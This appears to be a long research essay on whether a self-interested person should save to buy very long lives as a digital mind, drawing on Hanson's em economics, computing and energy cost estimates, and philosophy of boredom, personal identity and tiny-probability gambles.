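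Suppose a small saver cancels a $7,500 holiday and invests the money in the hope of owning part of a galaxy. The law would have to protect her tiny shareholding for an enormously long time, while also excluding billions of people who had no shares. A society unequal enough to exclude them might also let its largest owners take her share. This suggests that *p*, though not zero, is lower for small fortunes than for large ones, and that investing $300,000 rather than $100,000 might make little difference to her chances of owning anything outside the solar system.

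*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) recommends building up significant savings as a buffer against a collapse in wages. This reason to save doesn't depend on assumptions about emulations or million-year lives, and it is strongest for the first few years of expenses. L Rudolf L agreed that his own argument raised the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, but said he would be sad if a reader responded by taking a job in quantitative finance.

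Saving beyond such a buffer for selfish reasons makes sense only if something like the linear argument holds, or if the saver's wants are logarithmic and her savings are large enough to change her final wealth by a noticeable percentage. She also needs a rough estimate of *k*, because the same fortune buys 53,600 years if running a mind costs 10 units a year but only about 3,000 if it costs 250.

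## Hanson's economy of emulated minds: the price of a subjective year

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written about the economics of emulations since the early 1990s. He set out the main argument in "If Uploads Come First" (1994), an essay in the futurist magazine Extropy, and expanded it in *The Age of Em* (2016) into a detailed forecast of a society of emulations, which he calls ems.

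Hanson starts from the idea that engineers may learn to copy a brain before they understand it. A programmer can move old software to a new computer without knowing how it works, as long as she understands the language it was written in. Similarly, Hanson thinks engineers could make an emulation from a good enough model of each brain cell, while still being unable to design human-level AI from scratch. Human minds would then still be the best workers for many jobs, and anyone with spare hardware could make more of them.

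### Why wages fall and owners get rich

Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and is approached by someone offering to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her job or possessions, but it would have her training and could earn a lawyer's wage almost at once. She may agree if she thinks its life would be worth living on that wage, even if the copy has to borrow the price of its hardware, provided the wage covers the repayments. Each new copy lowers the wage a little, and she keeps agreeing until the wage reaches the lowest income she thinks worth living on. A lawyer with a lower minimum would continue for longer. The wage therefore falls to near the lowest that any capable lawyer will accept for her copies, and much of the profession may end up as copies of one person.

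In the book, Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 people have emulations competing for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within roughly four times the cost of renting hardware and utilities. If running a mind costs 10 units per subjective year, as in the earlier example, a worker would earn between 10 and 40. Hanson doesn't think this would make her miserable, since she wouldn't go hungry or get sick and would spend her leisure in virtual luxury. But she might work 12 hours of every subjective day and have little left to save.

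Someone who owns shares or land is in a much better position. Total wealth rises while wages fall, so she could stop working and still get richer. Hanson wrote in Extropy that such a person could become effectively immortal if she turned into an emulation and refused to make copies.

For her, the price of a subjective year depends on what other people would pay for the same hardware. At first that price could be far higher than the cost of making the hardware. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman calculates that an AI working every hour of the year at $100 an hour would earn close to a million dollars. An owner who used that AI's hardware for a quiet year would give up that income. As factories made more hardware, competition would push its price down towards the cost of production.

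### Speed and cost

A brain has a very large number of slow parts that work in parallel. To run an emulation twice as fast, a computer has to do twice as many calculations per second, which costs about twice as much. A mind at 1,000 times human speed therefore costs 1,000 times as much per calendar year, but the same per subjective year. Hanson thinks this holds from at least a million times slower than human speed to a million times faster, and he expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed.

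At very high speeds, the cost of running an emulated mind is no longer proportional to its speed, because engineers run out of work to divide among processors. At first they can speed up the emulation by replacing one chip that simulates a thousand neurons in turn with a thousand chips that simulate one each. Once every neuron has its own circuit, adding circuits doesn't help, and any further speedup requires each circuit to finish its own sequence of steps faster.

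In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson estimates where this happens. Real neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a computer needed 10,000 of those cycles to calculate whether a neuron should fire, the emulated neuron would still react about a million times faster than a real one. Signal delays give a similar figure. Signals travel at 0.5 to 120 metres per second in nerve fibres and at about half the speed of light in circuit boards, so an electronic brain the size of a human one could run between one million and 300 million times faster before delays held it back.

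Beyond that point, an owner who wants more speed needs faster circuits, which use more energy per step, or a more compact brain, which is harder to cool. Running 1% faster then costs over 1% more, and near the physical maximum the owner can't buy more speed at any price. If energy or cooling is expensive, the proportional range could end well below a million.

Socializing may also cost more at high speed. To meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other, and those running at a million times human speed within 15 metres. A fast mind might have to do without most of its friends or pay for a crowded location, which would raise *c*, the amount it spends on everything except running costs.

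Very slow minds run into a different limit, which Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains. A mind's memories take up the same storage at any speed. If storage costs *m* per calendar year and the mind runs at *s* times human speed, then

cost of running a mind for one subjective year = *k* + *m*/*s*

The second term is tiny at ordinary speeds, but it equals the first when *s* falls to *m*/*k*. Slowing down much further saves almost nothing. Using present-day hardware prices, Hanson's middle estimate for *m*/*k* is one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth.

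### Living off returns

Suppose a woman has wealth *W* that earns a real return of *r* a year. At speed *s* she lives through *s* subjective years per calendar year, so she spends *s* × (*k* + *c*). If she spends exactly her return, then

*s* = *rW* / (*k* + *c*)

This is the number of subjective years she gets per calendar year, for as long as the return lasts. With the earlier figures (a fortune of 1,000,000, a return of 1%, a *k* of 10 and a *c* of 8.6), it is about 540. A fortune of 2,000,000 would give her about 1,080.

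This works only up to the top of the proportional range, a million times human speed, which would take about 1.9 billion units. With more than that, she could buy extra years for a single mind at the same price only by saving the money and living for more calendar years.

Retired workers would live at the slow end of the range. Hanson thinks old emulations become too set in their ways to compete with younger ones, and he told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that their useful careers might last about a subjective century. A worker who retired with 100 units would have an income of one unit a year, enough to buy one subjective year every 18.6 calendar years.

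Living slowly also gives savings time to grow between one experience and the next. The table shows this for a return of 1%:

| Speed (human = 1) | Calendar time per subjective year | Growth of untouched savings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1 year | 1% |
| 1/100 | 100 years | to 2.7 times |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 years | to about 21,000 times |

Hanson likewise observed in Extropy that interest rates seem low to a fast mind and high to a slow one, so slow minds have much more reason to save.

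The most patient strategy would be to wait and spend everything at the end. Suppose the 1% return lasts 500 years. If the woman with a million units spends her return each year and her capital at the end, she gets about 320,000 subjective years. If she spends almost nothing for 500 years, her fortune grows to 145 million and buys about 7.8 million subjective years, or 24 times as many.

But running more slowly doesn't delay wars or collapses. Waiting another calendar year increases the number of subjective years she can expect only if her rate of return is higher than her chance of losing everything in that year. Hanson accepts that an unstable civilisation would limit the lives of slow retirees. At his middle estimate for the slowest sensible speed, a retiree would experience a thousand years of history in about three seconds.

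High returns may not last long either. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, and he thinks the era of emulations may last only a year or two, which a typical emulation would experience as one or two thousand years. Growth has to slow after that era, or after some later boom, because the economy runs out of energy and materials.

### How much computation there is

Estimates of the computation a brain needs have stayed within a fairly narrow range. Hanson assumed 10¹⁵ instructions per second in 1994, and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) used 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. Shulman suggests that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, may be comparable to a brain. These figures are guesses about software that nobody has written. An H100 also has far too little memory to store a brain's connections.

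Physics sets a minimum for the energy. Erasing one bit of information releases at least the temperature × Boltzmann's constant × ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second and each operation erases 1,000 bits, it uses at least 0.003 watts. A human brain uses 20. The next table turns these numbers into an electricity bill at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

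| Hardware | Power at human speed | Energy per subjective year | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 700 watts | 6,100 kWh | $610 |
| As efficient as a brain | 20 watts | 175 kWh | $18 |
| At the bit-erasure minimum | 0.003 watts | 0.025 kWh | a quarter of a cent |

If a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second instead, the first and last rows rise a hundredfold.

Even very efficient minds would have to pay for hardware as well as energy. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years adds $6,000 a year, ten times the H100's electricity bill. Better hardware might use less energy than the minimum in the table, because reversible computers can calculate while erasing very little. They waste less energy per step when they run slowly, but each step then ties up the hardware for longer. If a device takes *f* steps per second, its rent per step is proportional to 1/*f* and its energy use per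 step is roughly proportional to *f*. The total cost is lowest when the two costs are equal, which fits Hanson's estimate that emulations would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling.

Shulman's figures in the 80,000 Hours interview show how large the supply could be. Sunlight reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would provide roughly a million watts for each person now alive. At 20 watts per brain, that would power 50,000 brain-equivalents per person, where one brain-equivalent is enough computing to run a human-level mind at human speed. Shulman says that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat. Multiplying the two gives

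50,000 × 2 billion = 100 trillion brain-equivalents per person

Shulman mentions 50 trillion because he rounds the multiplier down to a billion. The larger figure is not an upper limit. Its multiplier of 2 billion is roughly the Sun's total output divided by the part that reaches Earth, so it assumes that people capture only about 5% of sunlight everywhere else too.

Eight billion people with 100 trillion minds each would have 8 × 10²³ minds in total. Bostrom's figures allow a rough check. He cites an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer built around one star. At 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain, that computer could run 10²⁵ minds. This is about 12 times as many, a small difference for such speculative numbers.

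An equal share of Earth's budget would run one mind at 50,000 times human speed, well within Hanson's proportional range. Even at a million times human speed, a mind of human size would use only one part in 100 million of an equal share of the solar system's budget. To use the rest for herself, she would have to make copies, enlarge her mind or store the energy for later, so the linear argument at this scale depends on whether those count as more life for her.

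### When everyone wants more years

One rich person can buy subjective years at a fixed price, but a whole population can't if the supply is finite. Suppose two owners with incomes of 30 and 10 spend everything on subjective years, and the available hardware can produce 400 of them per calendar year. The price will settle at 0.1 per subjective year, so the owners get 300 and 100. If the richer owner's income then doubles, the price rises to 0.175, and they get about 343 and 57. The poorer owner gets about 43 fewer subjective years, although her income hasn't changed.

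In general, when everyone's demand is linear,

a person's subjective years = total subjective years × her share of all spending

A growing economy helps everyone as long as it adds hardware and energy. Once it stops adding them, one person can gain subjective years only if another loses them. Absolute wealth is then a very poor predictor of how long anyone will live.

The price would be much lower if most people's wants were bounded. If everyone alive today stopped at 1,000 brain-equivalents each, together they would use one part in 100 billion of the solar system's total. The few people who wanted more could buy an enormous amount for almost nothing, and planets might be as cheap as Kokotajlo expects.

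In Hanson's model, new copies can become buyers of computing too. Even if everyone alive today had all the computing they wanted, somebody willing to make hard-working copies could borrow money and bid for the unused hardware. Hanson admits that few people today would want copies on those terms. But those few and their copies would soon outnumber everyone else, and the copies would share their originals' values much more reliably than children share their parents'.

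In a footnote to the Extropy essay, Hanson suggests that evolution should favour values that are roughly linear in resources, up to about the world's total wealth, because families of copies that always want more resources end up with more of them. If he is right, planets could stay expensive even if ordinary human self-interest saturates. But this wouldn't show that anyone's own life gets better in proportion to her wealth, since the selected values are about producing wealth and copies.

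Scarcity may also be a long way off. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts that there could be billions of digital minds by 2050 and that computing power probably won't be the main limit on their number. He expects people's interest in having such minds, and their comfort with them, to matter more. But he counts AI systems, such as companions and office workers, that have certain observable traits, and his forecast stops in 2050. It doesn't cover what would happen if rich people could buy themselves a million extra years.

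### Objections to the model

The economist Bryan Caplan complains in a 2016 Econlib critique that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Hanson can reply that wages and hardware prices depend on how emulations behave, whether or not they feel anything. That reply defends his economics, but a self-interested buyer of subjective years also needs emulations to have experiences, because otherwise the money buys only computer time.

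The assumption that emulations will arrive before human-level AI also looks weak today. The specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning. If AI systems can do more work than an emulation on the same hardware, few emulations will earn a living, and the forecast about their wages will be wrong. People with capital could still buy subjective years, because the relation between cost and speed doesn't depend on who does the work, but they would have to outbid the AI systems' employers for hardware. People without capital would have to rely on gifts or public support.

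Governments might forbid or heavily restrict copying. Hanson replied in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would go ahead anyway, and that people might make copies secretly even under a world government. In the book, he accepts that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. His reply seems reasonable if states compete, but less so if a few governments or companies control the hardware. A limit on copying might even benefit a self-interested owner, because fewer bidders would make her own years cheaper. She would lose only if the law also limited how fast she could run or how long she could live.

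A guaranteed minimum could protect people who own nothing. Shulman thinks democracies would redistribute more once natural resources limited growth. Taxes on work and investment discourage both, but a government could auction access to sunlight and share out the revenue without reducing the amount of sunlight.

Copying makes such a guarantee harder to keep. If governments reserved 1% of the solar system's computing for an equal minimum, everyone alive today would get a trillion brain-equivalents. But if every new copy could claim an equal share, the minimum would fall to about one brain-equivalent after 40 doublings of the population. At one doubling a month, that would take less than three and a half years. A law could prevent this by giving the minimum to each family of copies, so a person who copied herself would divide only her family's share.

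## A life of a million years: whether a self-interested person should want it

By Carl Shulman's figures, an equal share of the energy that people could collect on Earth would run one mind at 50,000 times human speed. At that speed, a million subjective years take twenty calendar years, so a life of that length may require few resources by the standards of a rich economy of digital minds. But the linear argument also depends on that life being a thousand times as good for the person living it as a life of a thousand years.

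This could be false for two reasons. Her later years might be worse than her earlier ones because she had run out of things worth doing. Or they might be just as good for the person living them, but the woman paying for them today might have little self-interested reason to care about that person.

### Boredom

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument against very long lives in a 1973 essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent to everything, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would end up like her.

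Williams distinguished desires that assume a person will be alive from desires that give her a reason to be. He called the first kind conditional, and wanting a dentist to fix a toothache is an example. Wanting to finish a novel or bring up a child may be categorical, meaning she wants to stay alive in order to do it. Williams thought that a person with a fixed character would eventually satisfy or tire of all her categorical desires. If her character changed enough to give her new ones, she would escape boredom, but her future life would serve the aims of someone quite unlike her, and she would have little reason to want it now.

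John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked pleasures that people can repeat without limit. According to a summary on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), such pleasures stay good if a person spaces them out instead of repeating them mechanically. This reply is stronger than it may seem, because the number of different pleasures she needs depends on how far apart she spaces them, not on how long she lives. If each pleasure took up a day and was fully enjoyable again after ten years, about 3,650 different pleasures would fill every day of her life, whether she lived for a century or a million years.

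However, the pleasures have to recover completely. If each repetition were only 99.9% as good as the one before, a pleasure she enjoyed once a decade would lose 1% of its value in a century. After 10,000 years it would be about 37% as good as at first, and however long she lived, its total value to her could never exceed 1,000 times that of the first occasion. Nobody who lives for ninety years could notice such a small loss, so our experience of favourite meals and old friends can't show whether pleasures recover completely.

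Other critics of Williams think some categorical desires never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and also mentions love, friendship and self-improvement. It also describes "recycling", in which a person forgets that she has satisfied a desire and so can have it again. A digital mind might find this easy, since it could delete its memory of a novel before rereading it.

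The scientist may need a bigger mind to hold what she has learned, and perhaps to understand harder ideas. Suppose that running costs are proportional to the size of a mind, and that she can afford to run a mind of human size for ten million years. If she has to keep growing to stay interested, her money runs out much sooner:

| How she grows | Years she can afford | Years with twice the money |
|---|---|---|
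| Not at all | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| By 1% of her original size each year | 44,600 | 63,100 |
| By 1% of her current size each year | 1,160 | 1,230 |

In the last row, doubling her fortune buys only 70 more years. Even if her life were fascinating throughout, its value would grow only with the logarithm of her wealth. Many people stay interested in life until they die, even though their brains don't grow. That is some reason to hope for the first row, but those people live only about ninety years.

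Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a "solved world" in which nobody has to work and people can redesign their own minds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate, though she might slightly change her standards of what is interesting each time she ran out. He thinks a few decades of study might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare, but that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, could be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

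This difference between interest and enjoyment matters for the linear argument. Suppose that a good year is initially worth 1, with 0.3 from tea and company and 0.7 from novelty, and that the value of novelty halves every century. All the novelty in an endless life would be worth about 100, but a million years of tea and company would be worth 300,000. Doubling her lifespan would still almost double the value of her life. Running out of novelty therefore caps that value only if the remaining pleasures aren't enough to make a year worth living.

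In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom suggests that rich experiences might make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't settle whether they do. Hammerton (2024), in a review with the same title, points out that Bostrom doesn't defend any account of how to weigh one against the other.

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's view, on which some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet would certainly be a bad one for someone who could never stop living. But a digital mind could buy its years in instalments, and give the rest of its money away if it got bored. Suppose a woman has a one in ten chance of never tiring of life, and will otherwise tire of it after 1,000 years. Enough money for a million years would give her 100,900 good years on average, and enough for two million would give her 200,900.

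She would need to notice that she had become bored and act on it. *When Death Comes Too Late* (Hauskeller 2021) describes the state that Williams feared as indifference to the world and oneself, and an indifferent person might not bother to stop. She could reduce this risk by arranging regular reviews in advance. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin 2014) distinguishes several kinds of immortality and of boredom, and argues that immortality doesn't have to be boring under various specifications of the two. That argument is about immortality, and a million years with a way out is much easier to defend than a life that can never end.

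### Whether enjoyable years make a life better

MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, agrees with Fischer that people needn't get bored. He sees no reason why a person should ever lose interest in living, given enough time between readings of *Pride and Prejudice*. But he denies that living longer always makes a life better. He argues that if Uncle Joe and Aunt Tillie both had full and happy lives, Tillie's extra six years have no bearing on how good their lives were. Nor, in his view, does one more beach holiday make a life better. He therefore rejects the philosopher John Broome's view that the value of a life is just the value of the good things in it.

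This challenges linear value more directly than boredom does, because it applies even if every extra year is delightful. But the examples involve small differences, and they concern how we would judge a finished life from outside. MacLean also thinks that a wretched toothache several decades ago doesn't make a life less valuable. A thousand-year toothache surely would, and if enough pain makes a life worse, enough pleasure should presumably make it better. He could answer that so much pain would ruin a person's projects, whereas extra pleasure would not change them.

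MacLean's view also doesn't give a self-interested person a reason to stop buying years. He distinguishes the value of a person's life from her interest in continuing it, and he accepts that this interest seems to have no upper limit. Someone choosing between death and another good century may care more about what she has to look forward to than about the value of her life as a whole. Her wants may never run out if self-interest includes those future goods. If it includes only the value of her whole life, they saturate once she has lived a full life, and MacLean thinks most people who reach a reasonable age have already done so.

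### Whether she should care about her distant self

Someone who avoids boredom by changing may end up with little in common with the person who paid for the long life. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's self-interested reasons to care about her future self are proportional to the psychological connections between them, such as shared memories and character traits. Labukt explains in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem* (2025) that a woman of 20 should therefore care much less about her well-being at 80 than at 21. She will still exist at 80, because each stage of her life is strongly connected to the one just before it, but on this view existing isn't enough to justify full concern.

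Jeff McMahan uses a similar idea, the time-relative interest. A person's time-relative interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and on how closely she is now connected to the person who would enjoy it.

To see what fading concern does to a very long life, suppose that every year is equally good but that she cares 10% less about each century than about the one before. The first century is worth 100 to her today, the second 90 and the third 81. Even an endless life is worth only

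100 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 100 / 0.1 = 1,000

The ceiling is always 100 divided by the fraction she loses per century:

| Length of life | Concern fades 1% per century | Concern fades 10% | Concern fades 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 years | 956 | 651 | 199.8 |
| 10,000 years | 6,340 | 999.97 | 200 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

If a self-interested person's concern for her future fades by 10% per century, extending her life from 10,000 years to a million is worth about as much to her as ten extra days of life now.

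Fading concern also changes how she should spend her money. With the earlier figures (a fortune of 1,000,000, a running cost of 10 and logarithmic utility), if she cared equally about all her years, she would live for 53,600 years, spending 8.6 a year beyond the running cost. If her concern faded by 10% per century, she would do best to start at about 1,000 a year, gradually cut back to 8.6, and run out of money after about 4,500 years. Doubling her fortune would add only about 700 years. Most of the extra money would go to luxuries in her early centuries, so the shape of her utility from consumption would matter again. As her fortune grew, the value of her life would keep growing logarithmically if luxuries had logarithmic value, but would have a ceiling if their value were bounded.

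The ceiling depends on her concern fading by a fixed fraction, and there is no particular reason to expect that. If she cared half as much about the second century as the first, a third as much about the third, and so on, a million years would be worth about 979 and two million about 1,048. That growth is roughly logarithmic and has no ceiling. If 5% of her concern never faded, perhaps because she would always keep some central traits and memories, a million years would be worth about 51,000 and two million about 101,000.

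A digital mind could try to secure that 5% by storing its memories and protecting parts of its character from change. The more it protected, the more it would resemble the person of fixed character who Williams expected to get bored. But a small permanent core may still allow a lot of variety. People today keep some traits for life while changing their jobs, friends and opinions.

Her later selves would care about their own lives, even though she is indifferent to them now. In the 10% example, the woman alive after 50,000 years would see another 1,000 years ahead of her, just as she does now, and would want to keep living. The ceiling limits how much she would sacrifice now for a long life, but it doesn't imply that she will ever be ready to die.

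#### Labukt's argument from metabolism

Labukt defends the far more extreme view that a person has very little self-interested reason to care about her life a year from now. He starts with a thought experiment in which a demon will scan a woman's body without harming her, build a perfect copy on Mars, and then make one of the two as happy as possible and the other as miserable as possible. If having a replica were as good as surviving, she should be willing to let a coin toss decide which of them is happy. Labukt thinks she clearly has reason to choose happiness for the original, and concludes that making a new body out of new matter weakens or destroys self-interested concern.

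He then argues that ordinary metabolism is no better. Replacing every molecule in her body one by one in a tenth of a second seems to him as bad as making a replica, and replacing 99.9% of them nearly as bad. He thinks spreading the replacement over several months shouldn't help either. He imagines an infection that replaces the molecules in her brain, either with a half-life of ten days and lasting twenty days, or with a half-life of two days and lasting four. Both versions replace three quarters of the molecules, and he doubts that she should hope for the slower one.

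The human body does something similar without any infection. Studies of mice and rats found an average half-life of about 10 days for brain proteins, and one human study suggests about 20 days. Labukt estimates that the relevant molecules in general have a half-life of at most a few months. If concern is proportional to the original matter that remains, and the half-life is three months, a million good years are worth only about as much as four good months at full concern.

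McMahan would reject the step from fast to slow replacement, since he thinks gradual change preserves more concern. Labukt objects that no particular speed seems important enough to mark the difference. Parfit would reject the argument at the start, because he thinks a replica gives a person everything that matters in survival. One could also reject the premises because the conclusion is so hard to believe. If a woman has good reason to avoid being tortured in ten years, and not merely because it would be bad for someone, then at least one premise is false. Labukt claims only that nobody should be confident that he is wrong.

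His argument would undermine saving for retirement as much as wanting a very long life. His first premise is more relevant here, since a person can accept it without the rest. An emulation made from a brain scan is a copy in new matter, so someone who shares his view of replicas has no selfish reason to buy even one digital year. If physical continuity matters, a mind that started out digital and stayed on one chip might have better grounds than a human for concern about next year, but only until the chip wore out.

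### Discounting one's own future

A person might also care less about later years simply because they are later, which economists call pure time preference. This is different from caring less about them because she might die first or expects to be richer by then, and it would remain even if she were certain to keep all her memories and traits.

If a person values each year of life 1% less than the one before, an endless life of equally good years is worth 100 times as much to her as its first year. The first century provides about 63% of that value, and the first thousand years almost all of it. Everything after the first 2,000 years is worth about as much to her as six seconds of good life today. She should therefore agree to give up the last 998,000 years of a million-year life in exchange for seven more seconds of good life today.

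Philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick have held that a rational person gives equal weight to all parts of her life, because the date of an experience does not affect how good it is. The seven-second trade supports this view, since it is hard to see how anyone who expected to live through the years she was giving up could justify the trade to herself. A defender of time preference can reply that self-interest depends on what a person wants, and that many people prefer good things sooner. But people often regret acting on that preference, so it may be closer to weakness of will than to a settled view about what their lives are for.

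Time preference looks even stranger for digital minds, because their subjective years may differ in length from calendar years. A mind running at 50,000 times human speed would live a million subjective years in twenty calendar years. If it discounted by 1% per calendar year, its last subjective year would still count for 82% as much as its first, and the whole life would be worth about 906,000 undiscounted years. If it discounted by 1% per subjective year, the same life would be worth 100. Someone who thinks pure time preference is rational would have to say which kind of time matters, and it is hard to think of a reason for choosing either.

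### Gambling for a longer life

Valuing years linearly has strange results when long lives are uncertain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a man on his deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and carries on in the same way, multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 each time:

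| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 1 million | 99.4% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies his expected years of life by 9.99. If he values each extra year equally and maximises expected value, he accepts all 50,000 trades and almost certainly dies that night.

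Beckstead and Thomas call a view reckless if it implies that, for any payoff, however good, and any probability, however small, that probability of some larger payoff is better than getting the first payoff for sure. A view is timid if there are cases in which no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. They show that every view is reckless or timid unless it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Someone who maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

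The woman whose concern fades by 10% per century is timid. She accepts four trades and stops at 10,000 years, which is already worth 999.97 out of a possible 1,000 to her, so a fifth trade would add almost nothing. She would turn down a million years, or even 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, if her chance of getting it were 0.1% lower than her chance of 10,000 years.

Diminishing returns don't protect people from recklessness unless the value of a longer life has a ceiling. A man who gained one unit of value from his first year and another from each tenfold increase in lifespan would stop after about 1,000 trades, with a 37% chance of surviving the night. But the devil could then tempt him with a ticket for a number of years with ten times as many digits, and could keep doing this until his chance of survival was tiny.

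Timid views have problems too. Suppose that the value of 10 billion happy years is very close to the upper limit. One gamble offers 10 billion happy years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads, and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that someone with bounded value may have to choose the first, because the extra years would be worth less to her than avoiding the extra second of misery. This seems wrong to them. They cite Williams as the classic source for the view that additional happy years have bounded value, but they are sceptical of it.

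They also object that timid views can make a choice depend on things it doesn't affect. If the ceiling applied to a whole life, for example, a woman who had forgotten whether she was 50 or 50,000 might need to know her age to decide how much the next century mattered. Fading concern avoids this problem because it depends on how far away the future years are from today, whatever her age.

Recklessness has consequences at least as bad. A lottery might offer a 1/2 chance of 2 years of life, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. The average number of years is infinite, so someone who valued every extra year equally would trade any life she won, however long, for another ticket. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person prefers any chance of living forever, however small, to the certainty of any finite life. She might spend her whole fortune on an improbable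 theory of physics that would allow endless energy, instead of buying her million years.

She could try to keep linear value and ignore very small probabilities. If she ignored anything less likely than one in 100,000, she would make about 11,500 trades before refusing, and by then she would have about a one in 100,000 chance of living. With a higher threshold she would stop sooner, but she would also ignore risks that sensible people insure against. Beckstead and Thomas add that, close to the threshold, a tiny difference in probability would matter more to her than any difference in how long she lived.

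For someone deciding whether to save, this is a reason to distrust the earlier rule at very low probabilities. Under that rule, she should save whenever the growth of her investments multiplied by her chance of using them is greater than 1. That is reasonable if the chance is one in three, but if the return were large enough, she would also have to give up most of her comforts for a one in a billion chance. The tickets give her less reason to doubt that a million years is far better than a thousand. The devil's sixth trade offers a 99.4% chance of a million years, and most people who expected to enjoy those years would think it overcautious to refuse.

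### Linear, diminishing and bounded self-interest

The table below shows how much a million good years, and two million, would be worth to a person today under each of these views. The unit is one good year that she cares about fully.

| View of self-interest | 1 million years | 2 million years | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Linear |
| Novelty fades but simple pleasures last | 300,100 | 600,100 | Close to linear |
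| Concern fades but 5% of it is permanent | 51,000 | 101,000 | Close to linear |
| Concern falls to a half, a third, a quarter | 979 | 1,048 | Diminishing, no ceiling |
| Boredom sets in after 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | Bounded |
| Concern fades by 10% per century | 1,000 | 1,000 | Bounded |
| Each subjective year counts 1% less | 100 | 100 | Bounded |
| Concern depends on keeping the same molecules | 0.36 | 0.36 | Bounded |

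MacLean's view of a life's value belongs with the bounded ones, although he gives no figure for what a full life is worth.

Value stays close to linear as long as some part of what makes a year good, and some part of a person's concern for her future years, never runs out, even if those parts are quite small. She could lose interest in Shakespeare and forget almost everything about her first century, and still have a self-interested use for twice the money. But if her concern fades towards zero by even 1% per century, an endless life is worth at most 10,000 good years to her, and nobody has enough experience of long lives to know whether concern fades that slowly or not at all.

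She may have to act without knowing which view is right. If she gives the linear view a probability of 1% and otherwise expects a ceiling of 1,000, the expected value of a million years is about 11,000, and that of two million is about 21,000. This assumes that a unit of value means the same thing on both views, which is debatable. Beckstead and Thomas also warn that anyone who averages over views this way becomes reckless if she gives a reckless view any probability at all. The problem is mild for a life of a million years, because a one in a million probability of the linear view adds only one year's worth of value. For a life of a billion years it would add 1,000, which equals the ceiling on the bounded view.

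## Faster minds, copies and larger minds

The simplest way for a digital mind to use more computation is to live longer, but it could also run faster, copy itself or make itself larger. Copies and larger minds matter most for the very rich, who could afford far more computation than one human-sized mind can use at any speed.

### Faster minds

A subjective year costs about the same at most speeds, so running faster mainly lets a digital mind live the years she has paid for in less calendar time. This is useful if something might cut her life short. If war has a 1% chance of destroying her hardware in any calendar year, she would survive for about 100 calendar years on average, which is 100 subjective years at human speed and 100,000 at 1,000 times human speed.

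She would gain less if everyone else sped up too, because history might speed up with them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions came at their usual intervals but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal human lifespan.

All this assumes that a pleasant subjective year is worth as much to her when it takes nine hours by the clock. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold as a principle that whenever the duration of an experience matters in itself, its subjective duration is what counts. Subjective duration here depends on how fast a mind runs, not on how fast time seems to pass. A stimulant might make someone feel that hours have gone by, but their brain is probably working at about its usual speed. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a prison sentence of four years by the clock would last 4,000 subjective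 years, which seems worse than four. However, *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis that defends the same view, notes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky state their principle without arguing for it.

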